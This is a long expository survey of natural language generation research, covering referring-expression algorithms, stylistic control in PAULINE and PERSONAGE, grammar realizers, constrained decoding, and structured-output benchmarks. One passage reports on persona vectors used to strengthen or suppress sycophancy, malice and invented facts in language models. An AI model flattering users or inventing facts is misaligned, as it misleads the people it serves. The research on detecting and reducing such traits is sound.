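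A rule against unnecessary words poses a different difficulty, because in general a program would have to try every combination of deletions and interpret what was left. Suppose a child has a pumpkin in one hand and a slice of pumpkin pie in the other. To shorten "the child holding a slice of pumpkin pie" to "the child holding a pumpkin", a program has to delete three words at once. Reiter therefore recommended rules about units of meaning. A program can quickly check whether any one property is unnecessary, whether one property could replace several longer ones, and whether a more ordinary noun would do.

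Four years later he thought that even these rules were too strict. People often include words they don't need. In a typical experiment, a speaker sees a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and has to identify the bird. The speaker says "the white bird", although "the bird" would be enough. Eye-tracking studies showed that speakers start talking before they have looked at all the objects. They may say "white" to exclude the black cup, then notice the white cup and add "bird", when it is too late to take back "white".

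Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, based the Incremental Algorithm on these findings. It goes through a fixed list of attributes and keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor. It never removes an attribute afterwards. In simplified form:

```
function Describe(target, distractors, attributes):
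    description = empty
    for each attribute in attributes, in order:
        value = the target's value for this attribute
        excluded = the distractors that lack this value
        if excluded is not empty:
            add value to description
            remove excluded from distractors
        if distractors is empty:
            add the target's type if it is missing
            return description
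    return failure
```

For example, a scene might contain a small black dog, a large white dog and a small black cat. The target is the small black dog, and the attributes are ordered type, colour, size.

| Attribute | Target's value | Distractor excluded | Description so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | dog | the small black cat | dog |
| Colour | black | the large white dog | black dog |

No distractors are left, so the program stops without checking size and writes "the black dog". If size came before colour in the list, the program would write "the small dog". Both descriptions are as short as possible here, because no single property identifies the target.

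The full algorithm also chooses how specific to be. It uses "dog" rather than "chihuahua" unless the narrower word excludes more distractors, and it checks whether the reader can recognize a property before using it. Calling something "the magenta plug" does not help a reader who can't tell magenta from maroon. Systems also had to allow for people interpreting ordinary expressions differently. For example, "by evening" meant different hours to different weather forecasters.

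The algorithm is fast because it does not look for the best attribute at each step. Its running time is roughly the number of distractors multiplied by the number of attributes in the finished description. An earlier method, the greedy heuristic, picks whichever property rules out the most distractors, so it must compare all the available properties at each step. It can still miss the shortest description. In one of Dale and Reiter's examples, the heuristic produces "the large red plastic cup" because "plastic" excludes the most cups at the first step, though "the large red cup" would have been enough.

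Whether the Incremental Algorithm reproduces human redundancy depends on the order of its list of attributes. It produces "the white bird", as people do, if colour comes before type, but "the bird" if type comes first. Dale and Reiter left developers to establish the order for each application.

Their argument also weakened the original reason for avoiding extra words. If people regularly say "the white bird" when "the bird" would be enough, hearers can't be drawing strong conclusions from every superfluous adjective. Dale and Reiter admitted that nobody knew enough to predict when hearers would draw such conclusions. They also reported a colleague's warning that people in such experiments may mention colour because they assume the experimenter varied it for a reason.

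### Testing the algorithm against people

Dale and Reiter had relied on other researchers' experiments, but van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues (2011), in *Generation of Referring Expressions*, compared the algorithm's output with a collection of human descriptions. Sixty people typed descriptions of pictures of furniture and photographs of men's faces over the internet. They believed that a program would use each description to find and remove the right picture.

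The comparison used the Dice score, which is twice the number of properties two descriptions share, divided by the total number of properties in both. If a person wrote "the red sofa facing right" and the algorithm produced "the red sofa", the score would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. For descriptions of a single target, the results were:

| Method | Furniture: mean Dice | Furniture: exact matches | Faces: mean Dice | Faces: exact matches |
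|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, best order tested | 0.92 | 61% | 0.84 | 45% |
| Shortest description | 0.84 | 39% | 0.76 | 34% |
| Greedy heuristic | 0.83 | 37% | 0.69 | 8% |
| Incremental, worst order tested | 0.78 | 19% | 0.34 | 0% |

The Incremental Algorithm ranked first or last among the methods depending on the order in which it considered attributes. For furniture, a method that added properties at random scored 0.84, better than four of the six possible orders. Developers could easily guess from earlier psychological research that colour should come first for furniture, but that research offered much less guidance on beards and glasses. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, and nine attributes allow 362,880. Van Deemter and colleagues concluded that a developer facing an unfamiliar subject might do better with the greedy heuristic. They also doubted that speed was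 a good reason to choose between the methods. If descriptions have a fixed maximum length, even exhaustive search is tractable in theory, although it may still be slow in practice.

Krahmer, Koolen and Theune (2012), in *Is It That Difficult to Find a Good Preference Order*, replied that a good order could be found from only a few descriptions. They ranked attributes by how often people mentioned them in small random samples from the same collection. For furniture, five descriptions gave an order as good as all 165. For faces, ten descriptions gave a mean Dice score of 0.68, compared with 0.72 for all 136, although exact matches rose from 21% to 32% with the full set. The most useful attributes appear in most descriptions, so they show up even in a small sample, and the order of the rest matters less.

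For these simple scenes, the reply seems right. A designer could control the descriptions by inspecting and reordering a short list, and fill it from a handful of examples. But both studies measured how closely the output resembled what people wrote, not whether readers found the object faster or drew false conclusions from the description, which was the problem that had started this line of research.

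Models that write descriptions directly from images make the same choices, but they have no list that anyone can reorder. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, compared several of these models with people on about 1,500 images. The models sometimes failed to single out the target, often added irrelevant detail, and too rarely used short spatial cues such as "left", which people found convenient. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones make such mistakes.

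### Turning style into choices

Hovy designed PAULINE (Planning And Uttering Language In Natural Environments) to choose words that would influence readers. The program had over 12,000 lines of code in a dialect of Lisp and could describe the same events in many ways.

Hovy (1987) explained why his text generator, PAULINE, had to interpret events before describing them. Its input for one story was a list of events in which two men, Jim and Mike, bumped, slapped and hit each other until Mike stabbed Jim, who died. When the program had more phrases to choose from, the verbs varied but the text still read like a list. When it interpreted the events, for example by recognizing a series of blows as a fight, it could report that Jim died in a fight with Mike, or that Mike killed Jim. Both statements fit the record, but the second blames Mike much more clearly.

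The user described the situation to PAULINE, including the speaker's opinions, the relationship between speaker and hearer, and the time available. The program translated this into intermediate goals, such as being formal, detailed or partial to one side, and attached concrete preferences to each. *What Makes Language Formal?* (Hovy, 1987) describes the rules for formality, which call for longer sentences with more subordinate clauses and no slang or contractions.

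Hovy found that stylistic goals work differently from content goals. A program can plan to state a cause before it builds a sentence, but choices between a neutral word and a loaded one come up only as it builds the sentence. His generator, PAULINE, therefore kept its stylistic goals active during sentence construction and used them to make those choices.

One of PAULINE's subjects was a protest at Yale in 1986, when students built a shantytown and the university had it torn down. From the same input, PAULINE described the builders as "a lot of concerned students" or "a few shiftless students", depending on which side it was set to favor. It relied on the same kind of inference that BabyTalk's designers tried to prevent, so designers can use explicit control over wording to slant a text as well as to keep it fair.

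François Mairesse and Marilyn Walker tested whether readers notice such settings. Their system PERSONAGE, introduced in a 2007 paper of the same name, recommended and compared restaurants in New York. Its dozens of parameters included how much to say, whether to prefer positive or negative facts, how many hedges such as "sort of" to insert, and whether to use exclamation marks. Mairesse and Walker took the values from psychological studies of how people with different personalities talk. For instance, the extravert setting produced longer and more positive texts, and the introvert setting used more hedges and negations.

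Researchers generated texts at the low and high ends of the "Big Five", the five traits many psychologists use to describe personality. A few expert judges then rated each text from 1 to 7, as if a friend had said it.

| Trait | Mean rating, low setting | Mean rating, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.96 | 5.98 |
| Emotional stability | 3.29 | 5.96 |
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | 5.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.71 | 5.53 |
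| Openness to experience | 2.89 | 4.21 |

The judges perceived all five traits in the intended direction, extraversion most clearly. They rated output from the high openness setting only slightly above the middle of the scale. Since the judges were few and knew the personality scales well, ordinary users might notice less. Mairesse and Walker later used ratings to train models that choose the parameter values.

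PERSONAGE expressed personality partly through its choice of facts. An extravert text with more positive content may mention a restaurant's good food and leave out its rude waiters, so a user who asks for a livelier assistant may also get a more flattering recommendation. A developer could see this in PERSONAGE and turn off the parameter for positive content while keeping the exclamation marks.

Users of a language model can ask for a personality in the prompt. Researchers can also change the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, did this for traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted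 one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector v. While the model writes, a program can then change the activations h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The method worked on two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, as judged by another language model that scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. It doesn't require a theory of how sycophantic people talk, whereas Mairesse and Walker had to find linguistic signs of each trait in the psychological literature and write code to produce them.

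The side effects of using these vectors are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that made them more sycophantic, more malicious or more prone to invent facts, then subtracted the corresponding vector while the models were answering. This reduced the unwanted trait, but subtracting the vector too strongly also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better and preserved more of the models' general ability. If the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the model's parameters less to produce it, and developers can remove the vector afterwards. PERSONAGE carried no comparable risk, because reducing its exclamation marks could not change the information it had about a restaurant.

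## What does a grammar guarantee, with and without a neural model?

Surface realization, the last stage of the pipeline, turns a finished sentence plan into a grammatical string. Researchers could specify this stage more exactly than the others because a formal grammar defines which strings are acceptable. Developers now use formal grammars to keep language models from writing malformed output. In both cases the grammar guarantees only the form of the output, and enforcing it on a neural model can change what the model writes in unexpected ways.

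### From a sentence plan to a string

SimpleNLG is a Java library that handles only this last stage. To produce "The boys left the house", a developer writes roughly the following, in the example that Gatt and Reiter (2009) give in *SimpleNLG*:

```
s = new SPhraseSpec("leave");
s.setSubject(new StringPhraseSpec("the boys"));
s.setObject(new NPPhraseSpec("the", "house"));
s.setTense(PAST);
```

The library finds the irregular past tense of "leave", puts the subject before the verb and the object after it, and adds the punctuation. With one more instruction, the developer can turn the sentence into a yes-or-no question. The library then adds "did" and uses "leave" instead of "left".

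Everything else is up to the developer, since SimpleNLG has no rules for choosing a sentence structure that fits a meaning. Gatt and Reiter designed it this way to give developers the full control they needed for specialized language, such as that of weather forecasts. As a result, the library doesn't reject poor choices. One of the paper's examples requests a "where" question about the object, "the house", and the result is "Where did the boys leave?", although a person would ask "What did the boys leave?"

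The subject in the code is a canned string, which the library inserts without analysing it. A developer who forgot to mark it as plural could get "the boys leaves the house" in the present tense. If a structure is incomplete or badly formed, the library doesn't crash and typically produces awkward but understandable text. That keeps a report generator running, but a developer can't assume a sentence's plan was sound just because the library produced the sentence.

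### Grammars that choose the structure

Larger realizers start from a description of the meaning and choose the sentence structure themselves. Three well-known ones worked in quite different ways.

FUF/SURGE, by Michael Elhadad and Jacques Robin, consists of FUF, a formalism based on unification, and SURGE, a large grammar of English written in it. The input and the grammar are sets of features with values. Unification merges them, fills in missing values and fails if two values conflict. Suppose the input has a plural subject and the grammar requires the verb to match its subject in number. The merge makes the verb plural, which gives "leave" rather than "leaves". If the input had also marked the verb as singular, the merge would fail, and the program would produce no sentence rather than an ungrammatical one.

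John Bateman's KPML, a system for developing grammars of several languages, used systemic grammar, which describes a language as a network of choices. The first choice is whether a clause is a command. If it isn't, the next is whether it is a statement or a question, and so on down to much finer distinctions. At each choice, the generator queries the application for the information it needs, such as whether the speaker wants an answer, and follows the matching branch.

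OpenCCG, by Michael White, keeps most of its grammar in its dictionary. The entry for "left", for instance, requires a noun phrase on each side to make a sentence. The program begins with words that express parts of the input meaning and combines them into longer phrases, keeping track of the parts each phrase covers. A sentence is complete when it covers the whole meaning. Usually several sentences meet this condition, and the program can use a statistical score to pick one.

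These systems guarantee that the output follows the grammar, including its rules of agreement. If the input is within the grammar's coverage, they can also guarantee that the sentence expresses all of the input and adds nothing. They don't check whether the input is true or worth saying, so a miscount in DrivingFeedback would appear in the output.

The grammar can also be wrong about the language. Neumann and van Noord, in *Reversibility and Self-Monitoring in Natural Language Generation*, describe a grammar that allowed English auxiliary verbs in any order. It accepted "Graham will be having traveled with his aunt" and gave "Graham is having grilled meat" an extra meaning it can't have in English, that Graham has been grilling the meat.

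### Parsing the output back

Neumann and van Noord recommended running the grammar in both directions to find such mistakes. A program can use a reversible grammar both to generate sentences from meanings and to parse sentences into meanings, with a guarantee that both processes finish. Developers who suspect that a parser accepts bad sentences can run the generator to see whether it produces any. The system can also parse every type of sentence it produces, which users tend to expect.

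A reversible grammar also lets a program check a sentence before using it. Suppose a help system wants the user to delete a folder by means of the system tools, and generates "Remove the folder with the system tools." The sentence matches the intended meaning, but a reader may understand it as an instruction to delete the folder that contains the tools. A generator that works only from meaning to text has no way of noticing this second reading. Neumann and van Noord's program looked for it as follows:

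1. Generate a sentence from the intended meaning.
2. Parse the sentence with the same grammar, and accept it if it has only one reading.
3. If it has more, compare their grammatical structures and mark the places where they differ.
4. Generate new wording for the marked places only, and parse again.
5. If no alternative works, move the marks up to the next larger phrase and repeat step 4.

They demonstrated this with the German sentence "Die Männer haben die Frau mit dem Fernglas gesehen", in which either the men or the woman may have the telescope. The grammar has no other wording for the marked phrases, so the program moves the marks up one level. It then finds a different word order, "Die Männer haben mit dem Fernglas die Frau gesehen", in which the men are using the telescope. If no unambiguous sentence exists, the program returns control to the planner, which can keep the ambiguous sentence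 or change the message.

The parser finds only ambiguities that the grammar describes. A sentence that joined the morphine and the vomiting with "and" would pass the check, because its grammatical structure is the same whether or not readers infer a cause.

A modern version of this round trip uses probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a training method that scores an output partly by the probability a language model assigns to the original input given that output. An output that omits part of the input should get a lower score, but a high score doesn't prove that the output preserves the meaning.

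### When do two formulas mean the same?

Generating from a meaning, or checking that the parser recovers it, requires recognizing when different forms have the same meaning. *The Problem of Logical-Form Equivalence* (Shieber, 1993) explains why this is hard. Shieber and Douglas Appelt ran into the problem when they connected KAMP, the planner that reasoned about the hearer's knowledge, to a generator with its own grammar.

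A grammar pairs each reading of a sentence with one formula, its canonical logical form. For "John threw a large red ball", this might be:

∃x. throw(john, x) ∧ large(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ ball(x)

The planner may supply the same conditions with "ball" first. The new formula is logically equivalent, but a generator that matches formulas literally will not find the sentence. It could try every order, but the number of orders grows factorially and reaches 3,628,800 for ten conditions. Other cases require knowledge of the vocabulary. "Clapton led Derek and the Dominos" and "Clapton was the leader of Derek and the Dominos" have different formulas, so the program needs a rule connecting "led" with "leader".

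A theorem prover doesn't solve the problem, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, the kind used in these examples, whether they are equivalent. Logical equivalence is also the wrong test. "Clapton led the band" is logically equivalent to "Clapton led the band, and either it is raining or it is not", but nobody would want a generator to use the two interchangeably.

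Some researchers had made the problem manageable by adopting a stricter definition of equivalence between formulas. Shieber objected that this only shifts the work to the planner, which must then supply each formula in the form the grammar expects, even though the two were separated so that the planner could ignore grammar. He and Appelt had used rewriting rules for the cases they met, a solution he called ad hoc. A full solution would need a notation that captures exactly the differences in meaning that affect wording, and he was not optimistic that anyone would invent one.

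Practical systems avoided the problem by having one team define both the messages and the rules that processed them. Language models have learned many such equivalences from text and usually handle paraphrases well, but they cannot prove that two statements mean the same thing. The problem returns whenever a developer wants to check a model's answer against a reference automatically.

### Masking tokens

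Constrained decoding applies a grammar while a language model is writing. At each step, the program works out which next tokens could still lead to a complete output that the grammar allows. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If P is the model's probability, x is the text so far and t is a possible next token, the new probability is

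q(t | x) = P(t | x) / (sum of P(s | x) over all allowed tokens s)

if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a grammar permits only sentences such as "You sped twice on King Street", with a choice of "once", "twice" or "three times". After "You sped", a model might give "once" a probability of 0.1, "twice" 0.6, "three" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.2. Masking removes the other tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8, so "twice" rises to 0.75 and "once" and "three" to 0.125 each. If "twice" is correct, the sentence will have the right form but the wrong number one time in four, because the grammar permits all three.

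Testing every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow, so tools do much of this testing in advance. These tools are commonly used to make a model write JSON, a text format for structured data, that follows a schema listing the required fields and their types. Outlines, a tool by Willard and Louf, compiles such a schema into a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. It can store the allowed tokens for each state, so during generation it only has to look them up.

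A finite state machine can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so grammars for programming languages need a parser that tracks which brackets are open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used the parser of Grammatical Framework, an older system whose grammars can be used both to parse and to generate text, to list the allowed tokens.

Tokens also often don't match the symbols of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a grammar with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. If a model writes "b" and then "v", the operator is still incomplete, so the parser doesn't advance. A second component, the lexer, must track the unfinished word and work out which tokens could continue it. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, made the preparation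 for such grammars 17.71 times faster than existing methods. They also found that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect output, so the guarantee depends on the software as well as the grammar. The guarantee also covers only finished outputs, and a model may reach its length limit before finishing.

### How masking distorts the choice

A mask checks only whether a valid ending exists. It takes no account of how likely the model was to write one. Suppose an output starts with A or B, and the model's probabilities are as follows:

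| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of starting this way and ending validly | Share of valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Without a mask, only 9.9% of the outputs would be valid, and about nine out of ten of those would start with B. Masking allows both tokens because each has at least one valid ending, so the program picks A 90% of the time. It then forces endings that the model would have written after A only 1% of the time.

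To preserve the model's preferences among valid outputs, the program would need one more factor. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write the correct probability as

P(t | x, valid) = P(t | x) × c(xt) / (sum of P(s | x) × c(xs) over all tokens s)

where c(xt) is the chance that the model, left to continue freely after t, would finish with a valid output. Here c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking in effect treats both as 1. Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impossible for most real grammars.

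The distortion matters when someone needs varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated test files for finding bugs in SQLite, a database program, and such files are more useful if they exercise different parts of the code. The distortion can also change a single answer. Suppose a form accepts only "approved" or "denied", and the model would most likely have written "approval depends on further documents". The mask permits "approv" and then only "ed", so the model writes "approved". A correction based on c would weigh "approved" against "denied" properly, but neither is the right answer, so the developer needs to add a third option to the form.

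### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model generate text without constraints and discard invalid outputs. This gives exactly the right probabilities, and in the example it takes about ten attempts per valid output. But for the SQLite files, only two of 500 attempts by an eight-billion-parameter model were valid.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding and an algorithm for it, ASAp, that learns from dead ends. ASAp starts by assuming that every permitted token will lead to a valid ending. Suppose it samples A, and the permitted next tokens have a total probability of only 0.01. It lowers A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009 and, still assuming that B always succeeds, now picks A 8.3% of the time. After it samples B, this rises to the correct figure, 9.1%. Real grammars have far more branches, and the algorithm can need thousands of samples before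 its estimates improve. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, who include some of ASAp's inventors, found that on the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

Their alternative is to generate a valid output with masking and then revise it repeatedly. Each time, the program cuts the text at a random point and writes a new ending. It then keeps the new version or returns to the old one, using a rule that corrects for how much masking favours each. In the A and B example, if the program always rewrites the whole text, it accepts every move from A to B but only about one in 90 from B to A, so over many revisions A appears 9% of the time.

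Sequential Monte Carlo works on several drafts at once. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined it with masking. The program repeats three steps:

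1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens.
3. Draw a new set of drafts in proportion to these weights, so that strong drafts get copied and weak ones disappear.

With ten drafts, about nine will start with A and one with B. After the next token, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and the B draft has 0.9. The B draft therefore holds 91% of the total weight, and most of the new drafts will be copies of it.

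The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. In one of Loula and colleagues' tasks, a model had to write a formal goal from a description of how some blocks should end up. Grammar constraints raised accuracy from 6.3% to 8.6%, and correcting the distortion added nothing. Accuracy reached 41.9% when the program also simulated a correct plan and checked whether the result satisfied the goal. For database queries, masking raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, correcting the weights raised it to 59.7%, and also checking that columns belonged to the right tables raised it to 62.0%.

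This kind of correction doesn't always help. On one task in *GrammarRL*, the full method with ten drafts scored 0.236, while taking the most probable permitted token at each step scored 0.339. Training the same kind of model to work with the grammar gave about 0.55 in a single pass. The checks in the second step differed from those of Loula and colleagues, and a poor check can steer the drafts in the wrong direction.

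Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance instead. For each grammar, they have a model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, note which are valid, and train a small predictor on the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. On 14 small grammars, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did. The method averaged 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. They tried only four database queries, and masking remained closer on one. They measured how closely the outputs followed the model's preferences, which is a benefit only if those preferences are good.

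### Using the meaning as the constraint

A grammar for JSON specifies a format, whereas Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019) used the intended meaning as a constraint in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*. The team, which included Michael White, who had built OpenCCG, borrowed the idea of tracking which parts of the input a sentence has covered.

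Neural generators at the time usually received a flat list of facts, such as a pub's name, its rating and whether it was family-friendly. The list did not specify which facts to contrast, so a model might learn to write that a pub is not family-friendly *but* is highly rated, which makes little sense to someone looking for a place for adults. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead gave their model a tree that joined groups of facts by relations such as contrast, as in the older planners.

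The model wrote labelled brackets around its phrases as well as the words, for example `[rating highly rated]`. The program allowed an opening bracket only if the input tree had that item in that place and the text had not yet used it. It allowed a closing bracket only once everything inside had appeared, with an exception for repeated items such as dates. Human judges then marked the texts as correct or incorrect:

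| Input and method | Restaurants: all | Restaurants: with contrasts | Weather: all | Weather: difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 64% | 31% | 77% | 79% |
| Flat list with counts of relations and sentences | 69% | 42% | 82% | 84% |
| Tree | 84% | 54% | 88% | 86% |
| Tree with constrained decoding | 86% | 66% | 92% | 93% |

For restaurants as a whole, most of the gain came from the better input. The constraint added only two points, though it helped more in the harder cases. For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, constrained decoding found no valid output, usually because the model got stuck on strings like "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues excluded these inputs from every model's results. Counting them as errors would lower the 92% to about 90%.

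The constraint also had a loophole, because the model could state an unsupported fact in ordinary words without bracketing it, leaving the program nothing to check. A realizer with an explicit grammar can rule this out, but somebody has to write the grammar.

### Valid output and correct output

Masking itself adds little time. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, masked outputs took less time on average than unconstrained ones, 3.0 seconds against 3.4 on the small grammars and 3.9 against 5.2 on database queries, perhaps because the masked outputs were shorter. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) also reports that its method, by preparing the grammar in advance and guessing several tokens ahead, is faster than unconstrained generation in many cases.

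By early 2026, many models could follow a schema almost every time. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into JSON. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and more than half of its records contained at least one error. The best models got 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text and 23.7% on the long meeting transcripts. Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own model came sixth. They turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so the models might have done better in normal use.

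Some of those errors are instances of Shieber's problem. If the reference answer is "American" and the model writes "United States", the value scores zero, as do correct values in the wrong order. With partial credit for matching words, GPT-5.4's score rises to 86.9%. Other errors are real, such as listing someone's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supports only "country music artist". Every schema validator accepts that value, because it is a string in the right field.

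Studies conflict on whether constraints make the content better or worse. Grammar constraints raised accuracy in all three tasks where Loula and colleagues used them. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tam and others in which requiring formats such as JSON impaired models' reasoning. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of one model with 405 billion parameters fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Averaged over all models, first-attempt accuracy fell slightly on three of four tasks and rose on the fourth, while final accuracy rose on all four.

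Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models could already do. A weak model that often breaks the format can gain a lot from a mask, whereas a strong model that already follows it can gain only a little. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a two-billion-parameter model gained more from a constraint than a 32-billion-parameter model did, provided that the constraint matched the code the task required. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that masking fixed the structure but left a gap in meaning, which varied with model size.

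*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results should be attributed to the whole combination of model, prompt, schema, decoding method and validator. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that each supported only some of the features a schema can contain. A guarantee that covers only supported schemas doesn't help a developer who needs an unsupported one. None of the modes produced valid output for company filings with a schema of 369 fields, and accuracy sometimes fell even when a mode accepted the schema.

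A schema can also make a model answer before it writes out its reasoning. One schema in Singh and colleagues' benchmark asks whether two film directors have the same nationality. It lists the directors and their nationalities first, then the yes-or-no answer, and the reasoning last. If a model fills in the fields in that order, the nationalities can inform its answer, but the written reasoning comes too late to do so. Moving the reasoning field before the answer fixes this and has no drawback.

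*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more general remedy, in which the model first writes a draft without constraints and then produces the structured version with the draft in its input. In a toy example of ordinary masking, the permitted tokens together had less than 53% of the model's probability at every step, and almost none at the start. When the model has a draft to follow, it should already give the permitted tokens a fairly high probability, so the mask changes less. The model may still copy the draft incorrectly, and it will probably repeat any mistakes in the draft, even if the JSON is valid.

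## Why was it hard to write down what good output is?

A schema validator accepts any string in the right field, and a realizer will put almost any plan into correct English. Somebody still has to decide which wind changes a forecast should mention, or whether six o'clock counts as "evening". Researchers call finding such rules knowledge acquisition. In *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) describe trying four methods for two systems and having serious problems with all of them.

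One system, STOP, wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking, and tailored each letter to the smoker's answers on a four-page multiple-choice questionnaire. Three doctors, a nurse and a health psychologist supplied the rules. They knew a lot about smoking and about writing for patients, but none was an expert at this task, because nobody wrote such tailored letters by hand. In a clinical trial, STOP's letters worked no better than a standard letter.

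The other system, SumTime-Mousam (SumTime for short), wrote marine weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs from the output of a numerical weather simulation. Here the team could work with meteorologists who wrote such forecasts for a living. They also had a collection, or corpus, of 1,099 forecasts by five forecasters, and the data those forecasters had looked at. By 2003 a weather company was using SumTime to write drafts for its forecasters to edit.

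A program can pass verification and still follow the wrong rules, so the team also needed validation, checking that the rules themselves are right. They tried to validate each rule against a different kind of source from the one it came from, comparing experts' rules with the corpus and showing experts the rules learned from the corpus. Reiter and colleagues recommend this over the usual practice of testing corpus-derived rules on texts held back from the same corpus, because those texts are likely to contain the same bad habits.

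### Asking experts for their rules

The simplest method was to ask experts. For STOP, a doctor drew a flowchart. For SumTime, a meteorologist designed a spreadsheet that encoded how to write parts of a forecast, including when a change in wind speed was large enough to mention.

| Final wind speed | Smallest change to mention | A change it would report | A change it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
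| 15 knots or less | 10 knots | 4 to 14 knots | 6 to 14 knots |
| Between 15 and 40 knots | 5 knots | 14 to 20 knots | 17 to 20 knots |
| Over 40 knots | 10 knots | 32 to 42 knots | 36 to 42 knots |

The thresholds depend on what the oil company's staff do with the forecast. Staff who unload supply boats can ignore a moderate change in a light wind, because it hardly affects the work, and in a very strong wind, because they won't try to unload the boat anyway. Between those extremes, a change of a few knots may determine whether they can unload the boat.

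The team based SumTime's first version largely on this spreadsheet, then compared its logic with the corpus. The forecasters seemed to describe trends instead of waiting for a change to reach a certain size. Linear segmentation matched their texts better. It fits straight lines to the data, merging neighbouring stretches as long as one line still describes them well, and reports the points where the lines begin and end.

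Sripada, Reiter and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Exploiting a parallel TEXT* with an invented day. The wind stays southerly, and its speed rises by one knot every three hours, from 5 knots at midnight to 13 knots at the next midnight. They compare segmentation with a single threshold of 5 knots, which an expert forecaster had suggested in another session. The spreadsheet's thresholds give a third result.

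| Rule | Readings it selects | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet thresholds | The first only, since the total rise is 8 knots and ends below 15 | No change in speed |
| Single threshold of 5 knots | 5 knots at 0000 and 10 knots at 1500 | S less than 10 rising steadily 8-13 by mid afternoon |
| Segmentation | 5 knots at 0000 and 13 knots at 2400 | S less than 10 rising steadily 10-15 by midnight |

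The 5-knot threshold selects 1500 only because the wind has risen by 5 knots by then. Nothing else happens at that time, but a reader may well conclude that the wind stops rising in mid-afternoon.

The meteorologist who had designed the spreadsheet agreed that segmentation was probably better. He explained that one reason for using the size of the change was that people who weren't programmers or data analysts could easily understand it. He was probably right that the importance of a change depends on what the reader will do with the forecast, and Reiter and colleagues kept that idea from his spreadsheet. The meteorologist knew which changes mattered and why, but he could not be expected to turn the way he spotted them into an algorithm.

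Even so, the flowchart and the spreadsheet were useful. They gave the teams a prototype that was easy to build and produced fairly plausible texts, which helped the teams explain to other experts what they wanted.

### Watching experts write

People often can't describe how they do skilled work, so the researchers also watched them do it. In a think-aloud session, an expert writes a text while talking into a recorder. Most of STOP's rules for content and phrasing came from 30 such sessions.

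In one of them, a doctor wrote to a smoker who had once managed to stop for several weeks. The doctor remarked that this was encouraging, because people who have already tried once or twice are more likely to succeed. The letter itself explained at some length that most people need several attempts. After several sessions, the team arrived at a rule that looks roughly like this:

```
if the smoker has tried to stop before
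   and the letter has a section on building confidence:
    add a message about earlier attempts
    if the smoker once stopped for more than a week:
        mention that success
    else if the last attempt was within six months:
        mention how recent it was
```

In one of STOP's letters, the sentence "You have stopped before for more than a month" replaced a whole paragraph by the doctor. Reiter and colleagues say this kind of simplification is common, partly because experts draw on far more knowledge than the program contains.

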